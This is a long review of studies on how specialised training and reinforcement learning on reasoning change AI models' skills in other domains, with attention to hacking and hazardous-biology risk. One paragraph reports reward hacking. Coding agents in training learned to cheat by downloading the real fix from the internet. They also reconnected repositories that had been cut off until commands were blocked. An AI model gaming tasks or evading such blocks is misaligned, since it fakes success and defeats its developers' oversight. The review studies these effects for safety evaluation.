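A developer can train a model from scratch on text from one domain, such as the biomedical text used for the early medical models PubMedBERT and BioGPT. This method gives the developer the most control, because the model learns nothing about a subject that is missing from its training text. But the domain has to supply enough text to teach the model language and reasoning as well as the subject. Developers can also mix in general text. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of 50 billion parameters trained from scratch for the financial data company Bloomberg on 51% financial documents and 49% general text.

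Continued pretraining takes a general model that has already finished pretraining and trains it further to predict text, now mostly from a chosen domain. Alibaba's Qwen team makes its coding models this way. For the 2024 version, the team trained on more than 5.5 trillion tokens and tried several mixtures of data. According to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025), a mixture of 70% code and 30% ordinary text and mathematics worked best, so coding models seem to benefit from a good deal of material that isn't code.

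Fine-tuning is the way to specialise a general model that needs the least data. Google made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 to answer medical questions. A panel of five clinicians prepared the training examples for the earlier Med-PaLM.

Specialised data can also end up in the general model. The pretraining data for the general Qwen2.5 model included mathematical data from Qwen2.5-Math and coding data from Qwen2.5-Coder. Comparing such a model with its specialised counterpart understates the effect of the domain data, because both were trained on some of it.

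### How general models overtook the early domain models

BloombergGPT was clearly better at finance than general models of its time, including some larger ones. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) then ran OpenAI's models on the same kinds of test and compared the results with Bloomberg's published scores. In the table, BLOOM is a general model with 176 billion parameters, and all scores are out of 100.

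| Financial task | BLOOM | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of news and microblogs | 53.12 | 75.07 | 88.11 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 76.51 | 82.20 | 86.00 |
| Answering linked questions about company reports | 36.31 | 43.41 | 76.48 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 55.56 | 60.82 | 56.71 |

Financial training gave BloombergGPT a 22-point lead over BLOOM on sentiment, although BLOOM had more than three times as many parameters. GPT-4, with no special financial training, beat BloombergGPT by 13 points. GPT-4's lead was largest on questions about company reports, which require several steps of arithmetic. BloombergGPT beat GPT-4 only at finding names, and this probably had little to do with finance, since the general model GPT-NeoX scored 60.98 on the same test.

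Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did better because it was larger, so the result doesn't show that the financial training was useless, only that general progress soon outweighed it. Much smaller models that other researchers fine-tuned for a single task did better than GPT-4 on some labelling jobs. One based on BERT, a small language model from Google, scored 95.36 on the commodity headlines. A model can have very uneven abilities if its task is as narrow as sorting headlines, but research requires a broader range of skills.

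In medicine, a general model outperformed specialised ones only after better elicitation. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Its method, Medprompt, shows the model similar solved questions, with explanations that GPT-4 wrote itself. It then asks each question several times with the options in a different order and combines the answers. With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2%, according to *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), and made 27% fewer errors than the best specialised model. This implies that the specialised model scored about 86.6%.

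Medprompt raised GPT-4's score by about 9 points over a simple prompt, so the score with the simple prompt must have been about 81%. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that medical training still gave an advantage. The comparison does include some medical material, because the solved questions came from the benchmark's own training set. But nothing else in the method is specific to medicine, and Nori and colleagues also used it on exams in law, accounting and electrical engineering.

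These comparisons set one company's specialised model against another company's general model. They show which product was better, but isolating the effect of specialisation requires two models with a common starting point.

### A coding model and its general sibling

Qwen3-Coder-Next, a specialised coding model, and Qwen3-Next, a general model, were built from the same pretrained base. Both have 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen team continued pretraining the coding model on trillions of tokens, including about 600 billion from whole code repositories. It then used supervised fine-tuning and trained four expert models, for web development, user experience, single-answer problems and software engineering. Finally, it trained one model to reproduce the four experts' abilities, a process called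 distillation.

| Test | Qwen3-Next | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code in several languages (Aider) | 52.90 | 66.20 | +13.30 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 51.79 | 58.93 | +7.14 |
| Short functions (EvalPlus) | 89.00 | 86.56 | −2.44 |
| Database queries (BIRD-SQL) | 66.62 | 63.56 | −3.06 |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT, February 2025) | 54.27 | 70.21 | +15.94 |
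| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 69.64 | 83.07 | +13.43 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 87.87 | 87.73 | −0.14 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 73.54 | 74.49 | +0.95 |

The specialised model improved unevenly even at coding. Its score fell on five of the ten coding tests that the team marked out of 100, and its average across the ten rose by 1.6 points. Its average on four mathematics competitions rose by 10.7 points. The coding average leaves out long repair jobs in real repositories, the main target of the training, because on those jobs the team compared the model with other companies' models and not with Qwen3-Next.

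The Qwen team takes the mathematics results as a sign that code reasoning transfers to mathematical reasoning. That is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate this effect, because the extra pretraining text included web pages about mathematics and the coding model also had far more training in total. The competitions are also short. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a 13-point gain is about four problems, although scores rose on all four competitions.

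Specialising in code barely changed the model's general knowledge. Across five tests of knowledge and science, the general model scored an average of 0.15 points higher. Training on trillions of tokens of mostly code neither added much science nor displaced what the base model already knew. Specialising in code does not seem to make a model forget its biology, at least judging by these general science questions.

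Some of the learning within coding was surprisingly narrow. The team trained the model on records of agents solving tasks with particular software tools. More of this training steadily improved results with the same tools but didn't transfer strongly to others. Practice with a tool set called OpenHands, for example, helped little with another called SWE-agent, although practice with SWE-agent helped moderately with OpenHands. Coding skill can therefore carry over poorly between two sets of tools even while mathematics scores rise by more than ten points.

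The report gives no score for offensive hacking, but two parts of the model's training are relevant. In one set of RL exercises, the model wrote secure code and repaired vulnerabilities. In another, on bug repair, agents learned unprompted to cheat by fetching the real fix from the internet. The team had disconnected the local copy of the code from its online source, but the agents reconnected it or downloaded the history by other means. The team then blocked commands that combined a repository link with certain networking terms, and says this effectively stopped the cheating. With the block in place, the agents still learned to work for longer, and their average rose from 50 steps per task to 130. Persistence and a habit of working around obstacles are also useful in an attack, but looking up an answer is much easier than breaking into a defended system.

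### A coding model that knew little else

DeepSeek-Coder, an older model that DeepSeek trained from scratch mostly on code, shows that a more lopsided result is possible. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) compares the 33-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder with Qwen's coding models, all before any chat training.

| Base model | Short programs (HumanEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH) |
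|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 33 billion parameters | 54.9 | 39.4 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 52.4 | 61.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 65.9 | 79.1 | 57.2 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25% and DeepSeek-Coder's 39.4% is poor. The smallest of the three models wrote short programs almost as well as DeepSeek-Coder and had far more general knowledge. DeepSeek-Coder probably knew little about dangerous pathogens if such knowledge rises with general knowledge, as it did among the models that Ren and colleagues studied.

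The Qwen model of about the same size beat the narrow model by 11 points on code and 40 points on knowledge. The Qwen team attributes its model's performance to training on a mixture of code, text and mathematics, and to starting from a strong general model. The Qwen models also came later, so better methods could explain part of the gap. The narrow model is the clearest sign that a developer can build a model that codes and knows little else, though it was a long way from being able to do AI research. The comparison also suggests that such a model would be worse at code because of its limited knowledge.

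### A security model built on Llama

Foundation-Sec-8B, by contrast, is specialised for security. It builds on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and its developers have released a version that follows instructions and a later one that reasons at length. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares the reasoning version with Meta's instruction-following Llama. The reasoning version did better on eight of ten cybersecurity tests. It scored 35.9 points higher at identifying attack techniques from written descriptions, and 22.2 points higher at tracing a reported flaw to the type of programming mistake behind it.

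On that second task it scored 75.3%, ahead of a general Llama model with nine times as many parameters (68.4%) and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B (71.2%). On multiple-choice questions about threats, it matched the larger Llama and scored slightly below OpenAI's model. On these tests, specialisation had roughly the same effect as a ninefold increase in size.

Outside security, the reported losses were small. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) reports that the earlier version stayed within 3 points of Meta's Llama on school mathematics, harder mathematics and coding. It was weak on MMLU, where it scored 60.2%, and its developers acknowledge that this may reflect a narrow base of knowledge. The gains above come from the later version, so the gains and losses don't strictly describe a single model.

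Security knowledge and coding skill therefore changed separately in a small model. This is encouraging for efforts to separate the two, but the tests measure what an analyst knows about attacks, and a model that can name the technique in an incident report may still be unable to carry it out.

### OpenAI's coding models became its best hackers

OpenAI's Codex models provide more direct evidence about hacking. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in late 2025, on real software engineering work such as proposing changes to a program, reviewing code and building web pages. VentureBeat reported that the model scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 73.7% for the previous Codex model, and 79.9% on a test based on freelance programming jobs, up from 66.3%. It was also more capable at hacking than any model OpenAI had deployed before, including the company's general-purpose models.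 It scored 76% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 50% for GPT-5-Codex, two releases earlier.

OpenAI attributes the improvement on long coding and hacking tasks to the model's ability to keep working after it fills its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. That ability isn't specific to hacking, which supports the idea that better coding agents become better attackers. But the listed training tasks are only examples, so training may also have included security exercises, and the published scores compare one Codex model with another, not with the general model it came from.

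The specialisation did not reduce the model's other dangerous skills. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in biology, as it did its other recent models, and the model fell just short of High in hacking. High is the level below Critical in OpenAI's safety policy and requires additional safeguards.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first OpenAI model to receive the High classification for cybersecurity. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI trained it directly to identify software vulnerabilities, so researchers can't use this or later Codex models to measure how much hacking skill comes from coding practice alone.

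OpenAI's specialised coding models also stopped being clearly separate from its general ones. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex combined the coding ability of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and knowledge of the general model GPT-5.2. There was no general GPT-5.3 Thinking. The next general model in the series, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was the first general model to need safeguards for High cyber capability, which OpenAI adapted from GPT-5.3-Codex within about a month.

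### A protein model against a general one

ESM-2 is more specialised than any of these coding models. It is a language model trained on protein sequences instead of human text, so it can't write a program or answer a question. Anthropic used ESM-2 as the benchmark in one of two tests of Claude Opus 5 that it ran with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company.

The test concerns adeno-associated viruses, which don't cause disease and are used in gene therapies to carry DNA into cells. Dyno supplied 1,000 unpublished versions of the virus's protein shell, each with a short inserted sequence. The model had to estimate the probability that each version would still assemble properly. It received no examples with known results and could submit only once. Anthropic scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing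 scores 50%.

Opus 5, a general model, did better on average than a simple application of ESM-2, a specialised protein model. Opus 5 had no protein model to use and reasoned from what it knew about the virus. The comparison isn't demanding, though. A protein engineer would normally adapt ESM-2 to the problem, and no human took the test.

In other versions of the test, which are closer to AI research, Opus 5 had to train its own protein model using a chip, 24 hours and a collection of public protein sequences. Some of the data was misleading, partly because it came from a different type of the virus. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 found much the same problems, but Opus 5 acted on them more consistently and got better results from two of the three collections. So ordinary machine-learning skills, such as cleaning data, improved predictions about a virus's shell.

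The second Dyno test is the RNA task on which Opus 5 beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people. The participants were supposed to spend at most two or three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens. In one of its eight attempts, Opus 5 predicted the scores of the best sequences more accurately than the top human had, but its average did not beat the top human on the main measures. When Anthropic gave the models eight earlier attempts with their scores and a full day to improve on them, Opus 5 fell slightly behind Mythos 5 on all but one measure.

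Anthropic treats both tests as early indicators of biological design skill, which is necessary but far from sufficient for designing a dangerous agent. The tests are weak evidence about specialisation because Anthropic hasn't said how much biology Opus 5 practised in training. They do show that keeping biological design in separate, specialised tools would not keep it out of a strong general model.

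### What a skill profile can reveal

Most specialised models begin as general ones, so their profiles show what the additional training changed but are weak evidence of which skills depend on each other. Qwen3-Coder-Next answers graduate science questions as well as its sibling because both learned the science in the same pretraining, so its scores don't show that coding requires biology. DeepSeek-Coder, whose training began with code, is better evidence, and it suggests that ordinary coding needs rather little general knowledge.

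Developers also try to prevent uneven skill profiles. The Qwen team writes that it wanted its 2024 coder to keep as much of the base model's general ability as possible, and it limited synthetic data in the 2026 model partly to avoid over-specialisation. An even profile is therefore the intended result of the training and does not show that the skills are inseparable.

No published test seems to document a specialised coding model that is strong at software and weak at hacking. OpenAI's coding models seem to be strong at both, and Opus 4.8, the nearest example, is a general model. The lack of examples may partly reflect a lack of testing. Anyone can download Qwen3-Coder-Next and Qwen3-Next, so an outside group could give both the same short hacking tasks, with the same tools and budget, and see whether the coder's lead in code editing comes with a lead in hacking. Starting with short tasks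 would make sense because models of this strength would probably fail at exploit development whether or not their coding had improved.

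## Reinforcement learning on reasoning and its effects in other domains

OpenAI and Alibaba built their coding models by combining RL with other training methods. Smaller research groups have studied RL on its own. They take an open model, train it with RL on only mathematics, code or puzzles, and test it before and after on subjects it did not practise. This resembles the two-copy experiment behind the transfer ratio, except that the researchers mostly compare the trained model with the original, without a control run on neutral material. The model nearly always improves in the subject it practises. Its scores in other subjects have risen, fallen or stayed flat, depending on the model and the test.

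### How the training works

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used a typical recipe. In each training step, the model writes 16 answers to each of 512 problems. A program compares each final mathematics answer with the known solution and awards 1 or 0, ignoring the reasoning that led there. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem:

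advantage = (reward of the answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a cap that discourages large changes in a single step. After 200 steps, the model has generated about 1.6 million answers.

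The model never sees a worked solution. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about a 28% chance of getting at least one of 16 attempts right, while one that solves it 0.1% of the time has less than a 2% chance. RL therefore works on things the model can already do occasionally, which makes it hard to tell whether training taught an ability or elicited one the model already had.

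### The same mathematics practice in two models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two open models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, for 200 steps on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The Qwen model had only finished pretraining, while Google had already trained the Gemma model to follow instructions. They tested both models on four mathematics benchmarks and fourteen others. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

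| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 14.0 | 25.2 | 17.4 | 21.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
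| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

Qwen gained 12 points on average across the four mathematics tests and Gemma gained 2. On eight of the fourteen other tests, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions, although a few of those changes were under a point. Dividing the change on GPQA by the average mathematics gain gives a rough transfer ratio of 0.4 for Qwen and −1.0 for Gemma. Gemma's ratio means little because its mathematics gain was so small, but the Qwen results alone gave no reason to expect Gemma's science score to fall.

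Several of the large changes probably have little to do with reasoning. For example, Qwen's score on questions about a passage rose by 42 points after mathematics training, which is unlikely to have improved its reading that much. The model more likely learned to finish with a short, clear answer that the scoring program could match.

The fall in tool use is similar. Cheng, Huang and colleagues describe a question that asked for five facts about axolotls, a kind of salamander. The original Qwen model made one correct call to the right tool. The trained model could still use the tool and made the same correct call, but it had picked up a bad habit of carrying on afterwards. It made up the rest of the exchange and called the tool again, so the grader marked it wrong.

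In a second Qwen run, the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to the mathematics and kept the number of steps the same. The CodeContests score rose to 30.2%, compared with 23.6% after mathematics alone. The AIME 2024 mathematics score also rose, to 46.2% instead of 33.1%, and GPQA rose to 49.7%. Tool use and instruction following ended slightly lower than in the mathematics-only run. This mixture is more realistic for an AI developer, and with it the skills that research needs did rise together.

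They also continued both Qwen runs to step 350 to check whether early results predict later ones. Over the first 200 steps of the mathematics-only run, their fitted curve implies that each doubling of computing time added about 4 points on AIME 2024, 3 on planning and 1 on LiveCodeBench. Such curves forecast later mathematics scores well, but coding and planning scores less reliably. A developer can apparently predict a model's gains in the subject it trains on better than its gains in other subjects, which would include hacking if the company trained only for research.

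### Many attempts instead of one

A single-try score shows how often a model succeeds, but not how many problems it could solve with enough attempts. Researchers measure the latter with Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N tries. If a model solves a given problem with probability *p* on each try, then

chance of solving it within N tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^N

and Pass@N is the average of this over all the problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues drew 1,024 answers to every question. The table shows the effect of mathematics training on three tests, including BoxNet, a puzzle task on which both models start out weak.

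| Test and model | One try, before → after | 1,024 tries, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BoxNet, Qwen | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
| BoxNet, Gemma | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, Gemma | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |

On AIME 2024, Qwen doubled its single-try score but solved fewer problems in total. The drop was only two questions out of 30 and could easily be chance, since the original model had solved one of them three times in 1,024 tries and the other once. The changes on BoxNet are larger and harder to attribute to chance. Gemma became slightly less reliable on a single try there, but the share of puzzles it could eventually solve nearly doubled.

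On programming contests, the run that mixed mathematics and code raised Qwen's single-try score from 19.7% to 31.6%, mostly by making the model more accurate on problems it could already solve. The model also lost the ability to solve some problems. One asks for the sum of all pairwise differences in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The original model solved it in 375 of 1,024 tries, sometimes by sorting the list first, which is fast. After training, every program the model wrote for it was too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the original model gave no correct answers and the trained model gave 74.

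### Fewer strategies, used more often

To see how mathematics training had changed the answers, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the original Qwen model with the mathematics-trained one on 240 questions from six benchmarks, with 16 answers per model and question. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, described the strategy in each answer and then grouped answers that used the same strategy. It was not told which model had written them. A stronger model checked the labels. Working through all cases and simplifying the algebra counted as different strategies, but a change of notation or an arithmetic slip did not make a strategy different.

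The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.78. On one programming question, the original model used three approaches, while the trained model used a binary search over a sorted list in all 16 answers.

About one in eight answers (12.7%) from the trained model used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may reflect new skill, but most could be ones that the original model uses only rarely, because 16 answers are a small sample. A strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time, and one that it uses 1% of the time will be missing 85% of the time.

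### A worked example with three strategies

Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose that RL mostly changes how often a model uses the strategies it already has. In their simplified account, a model first picks a strategy from a fixed set and then carries it out. Training raises the share of strategies that gave right answers on the practice problems. The change carries over to a new question to the extent that the model represents the question in a similar way internally. With a single practice problem, the rule is

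new share of a strategy ∝ old share × (its share on the practice problem after training ÷ before)^similarity

where ∝ means "proportional to", because the shares still have to add up to 100%. At a similarity of 0, nothing changes. If training goes on long enough, only the strategies with the most support from similar practice problems survive, and they keep their old proportions to each other.

Before training, a hypothetical model approaches a new question by deriving the answer step by step 50% of the time, trying small cases 30% of the time, and working backwards from the goal 20% of the time. Only the first two strategies solve the practice problems. After long training, the model derives the answer 62.5% of the time (50 ÷ 80), tries small cases 37.5% of the time (30 ÷ 80), and never works backwards. If it always carries out its chosen strategy correctly, whether it does better on the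 new question depends on which strategies can solve that question.

| Strategies that solve the new question | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving or small cases | 80% | 100% |
| Small cases only | 30% | 37.5% |
| Small cases or working backwards | 50% | 37.5% |
| Working backwards only | 20% | 0% |

The same training produces positive transfer in the top two rows and negative transfer in the bottom two, although the model has learned no new strategy. It can also raise the score on a single try while reducing the number of problems solved over several tries. If a benchmark has three questions of the top kind for every one of the bottom kind, success on one try rises from 65% to 75%, but the share solved within ten tries falls from 97% to 75%, because the original model would usually have worked backwards at least once.

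Two models with different starting habits can therefore respond to the same practice in opposite ways, as Qwen and Gemma did. On this account, research practice should help with hacking where both reward the same strategies. For example, guessing what is wrong with a program and testing the guess is useful for both debugging and attacking. Ordinary research tasks don't reward staying unnoticed, and evasion was the skill that barely changed between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's tests.

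This account has a serious gap. It assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it shows how RL could produce these results without teaching new ones, but not that RL never teaches new ones. The researchers also didn't measure how similar real test questions are to the practice problems, or which strategies each benchmark requires, so they can explain afterwards why Qwen's planning improved and Gemma's got worse, but they could not have predicted either change.

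### Practice in one subject, tests in others

Earlier experiments, mostly on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, also found a mixture of gains and losses. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, code and puzzles. Training on 10,000 varied mathematics problems raised the pretrained model's average score on two logic-puzzle tests from 9.07% to 24.08%, but lowered its average on two coding tests from 67.46% to 60.60%.

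That coding average combines a rise from 70.1% to 82.0% on HumanEval with a fall from 64.8% to 39.2% on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. The researchers gave the model three solved examples before each MBPP question and none before each HumanEval question, so the training may have changed how the model responds to examples more than how well it programs.

Coding performance fell much further when the model trained only on a different kind of mathematics, the CountDown game, which involves reaching a target using a few given numbers. Its coding average dropped to 29.59%, while the instruction-tuned version of the same model lost only 2 points after the same training.

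Training on code raised the instruction-following version of the model from 69.0% to 72.0% on MATH500 but lowered the pretrained version from 56.4% to 50.8%. Li, Pan and colleagues found that the pretrained version had picked up the rigid layout of the coding exercises, so the grader often couldn't find its answers to other questions.

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether model size affects transfer by training Qwen2.5 models from half a billion to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, with three runs of each configuration. Scores rose on mathematics tests that the models had not trained on. They stayed roughly flat at every size on HumanEval and on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. On Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, the larger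 models got worse, most clearly at 14 billion parameters. This is the strongest evidence against broad transfer because it covers so many sizes and uses repeated runs. It also contradicts the gain on Zebra puzzles that Li, Pan and colleagues saw in the 7-billion-parameter model, whose score on them had started at 0.27%.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six subjects in turn. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose after training on other subjects, especially on easier tests. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and questions about tables rose little unless the model trained on those tasks directly. The researchers suggest that pretraining had covered mathematics, code and science so thoroughly that almost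 any practice could bring the knowledge out. Pretraining text also includes virology papers, so by this reasoning scores in hazardous biology would rise too. But they reported each run at the point where its average score across the test tasks was highest, which favours finding transfer and hides damage later in training.

In a separate experiment, however, training the smaller model on mostly hard mathematics, rather than a mixture of easy and hard problems, gave better results on AIME 2024 (21.7% against 15.8%) but worse results on HumanEval (73.1% against 82.3%). The HumanEval score had collapsed after about 100 steps. Training on harder problems may push a model further from its general behavior, but one pair of runs isn't enough to establish this.

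A small model made large gains in subjects it was not trained on. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers, and used them to train a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised its algebra score by 21.8 points, although the model improved little at the games themselves. The algebra gain can therefore hardly have come from skill at the games. The model must have learned something more general, such as working step by step or formatting its answers correctly. Part of the reward in these runs was for correct formatting.

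### How far transfer goes within mathematics

Whether skills transfer between neighbouring kinds of mathematics matters for whether they transfer between AI research and hacking, which are further apart. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems at a time and tested it on three kinds of new problem.

Some test problems were harder versions of those used in training. Scores on these rose by 53 points for Zebra-style logic puzzles but only 8 points for geometry, and the gains shrank as the problems got harder. After a model was trained on easy problems about greatest common divisors, its score rose from 6% to 10% at the next level of difficulty and stayed at 3% two levels further up.

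Other problems combined two skills that the model had practised. Training improved its performance on each skill alone, in one case raising its score on rotating polygons from 13% by nearly 70 points. On the combined problems, it typically gained about 6 points, but it gained nothing on those combining common divisors with polynomial roots.

The remaining problems looked familiar, but the practised method failed or took far too long. Scores on these problems mostly stayed near zero. On a problem about matrices, training on the ordinary version lowered the model's score from 70% to 40%. The strategy account predicts this when training favours a method that doesn't suit the new question.

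Exploit development combines skills such as reading code, reasoning about memory and persisting through many steps. If these results held for large models, a developer could train those skills for research without also producing a model that can combine them to develop exploits. The results probably hold less well for frontier models. Opus 5 became far better at exploits than Opus 4.8 without any deliberate hacking practice, according to Anthropic. Results from a small model trained on 1,000 problems of one type are weak evidence about the effects of much longer and more varied training.

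The table shows the results from all six studies. Changes are in percentage points, and each row compares a trained model with its untrained version unless otherwise noted.

| Study and model | Practised | Gains elsewhere | Losses elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Qwen3 14B | Mathematics | Planning +11.8, programming +5.9, science +4.9 | Tool use −8.2, instructions −6.6 |
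| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B | Mathematics | Passage questions +26.3, tool use +9.3 | Planning −4.3, programming contests −3.4, science −2.2 |
| Li, Pan and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | Logic puzzles +15.0 | Coding −6.9 |
| Li, Pan and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Code | Zebra puzzles +31.0 | MATH500 −5.6 |
| Cheng, Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Hard mathematics, compared with mixed | One test on tables +3.5 | HumanEval −9.2 |
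| Tan, Geng and colleagues, Qwen2.5 0.5B to 72B | Mathematics | Almost none outside mathematics | Zebra puzzles, in larger models |
| Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | One type of mathematics problem | Harder versions of the same problem, up to +53 | Matrix problem needing a new method, −30 |
| Stojanovski and colleagues, Qwen2.5 3B | Algorithmic tasks | Algebra +29.1, geometry +22.3 | None reported for this run |

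### Why the results conflict

The effect of RL on other domains depends a good deal on the starting model. A model straight from pretraining often knows an answer but fails to present it in a form that a grader accepts, so almost any RL can help it, and the wrong kind can train it into an answer format that fits only one subject. A model that already follows instructions has less to gain or lose in this way. The difference is clearest in the CountDown runs, where the pretrained version lost 38 points and the instruction-following version lost 2. Models from different companies also respond differently. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a Qwen model and one of Meta's Llama models, both with 3 billion parameters, on the same mathematical puzzles, and the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on the MATH benchmark while the Llama model gained 1.1.

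The studies also differ in what they call transfer. Scores improve readily on easy tests in well-covered subjects, but not on hard tests or unfamiliar puzzles. One group reports the best result from a training run, while another reports results throughout the run. Prompts also differ, including in the number of solved examples shown. Such choices could produce changes as large as several of the smaller ones in the table.

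RL on reasoning seems to reliably improve the practised subject and often improve neighbouring ones in models with room to improve, while its effect on more distant subjects seems small and hard to predict. Huan and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL transfers more broadly than training on example answers and does less damage to other abilities. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, using mathematics problems that Huan's group assembled, saw the same contrast in Gemma, where imitating example answers lowered every score outside mathematics. But RL also caused forgetting in their experiments.

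### Bringing out an ability or teaching a new one

Many researchers think that RL on reasoning mainly elicits abilities the model already acquired in pretraining. As evidence, Cheng, Hao and colleagues note that some Qwen models improved at mathematics when the rewards were random or deliberately wrong, and some improved after practice on a single problem, though neither could teach much mathematics. The effect is much weaker in other model families. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models did better than the original models when given a few tries but worse when given many, as one would expect if training narrowed an existing range of solutions.

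By contrast, the trained models of Cheng, Hao and colleagues solved more Zebra puzzles, which are probably rare in pretraining text, than the originals did, even with many attempts. On AIME, their 7-billion-parameter model fell behind the original once both had about 64 tries, but the 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead throughout, possibly because larger models have more to discover during training. Raising the randomness of the trained model's answers also recovered some of the lost range, so a fall in Pass@N doesn't always mean that the model has lost an ability.

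No practical number of attempts can prove that a model lacked an ability before training. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries on average, a test with 1,024 tries has less than a 10% chance of finding a solution, and most testers would conclude that the model lacks the ability. If training raises the rate to one in 100, the same test will almost always find a solution, and the ability will look new. The lamp problem that Qwen solved 74 times after training and never before may be an example. Zero successes in 1,024 tries shows only, with 95% confidence, that the original success rate was below about 0.3%.

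For dangerous capabilities, the size of an increase may matter more than its origin, and the size depends on whether the model gets one try or many. An attacker can check automatically whether an exploit works and can run a thousand attempts, so the chance that the model succeeds at least once in a thousand tries is a good guide to the danger. A novice following laboratory advice has no such check and can tolerate only a few failures, so the single-try success rate matters more. RL on mathematics sometimes raised one of these rates and lowered the other. A tester who measured only single tries would have reported that Gemma got worse at BoxNet, even though it could solve nearly twice as many puzzles when given many tries.

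### No tests of hacking or hazardous biology

None of the six studies lists a test of hacking or weapons-related biology among its benchmarks. They show how practice at one kind of reasoning affects coding, science questions and puzzles, so any conclusion about dangerous skills has to be inferred from those results. Another group could test dangerous skills directly with relatively little compute, because Cheng, Hao and colleagues have published their trained models, which started from freely available Qwen models. The group could compare the trained models with the originals on the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge and a set of short hacking tasks, without training anything.

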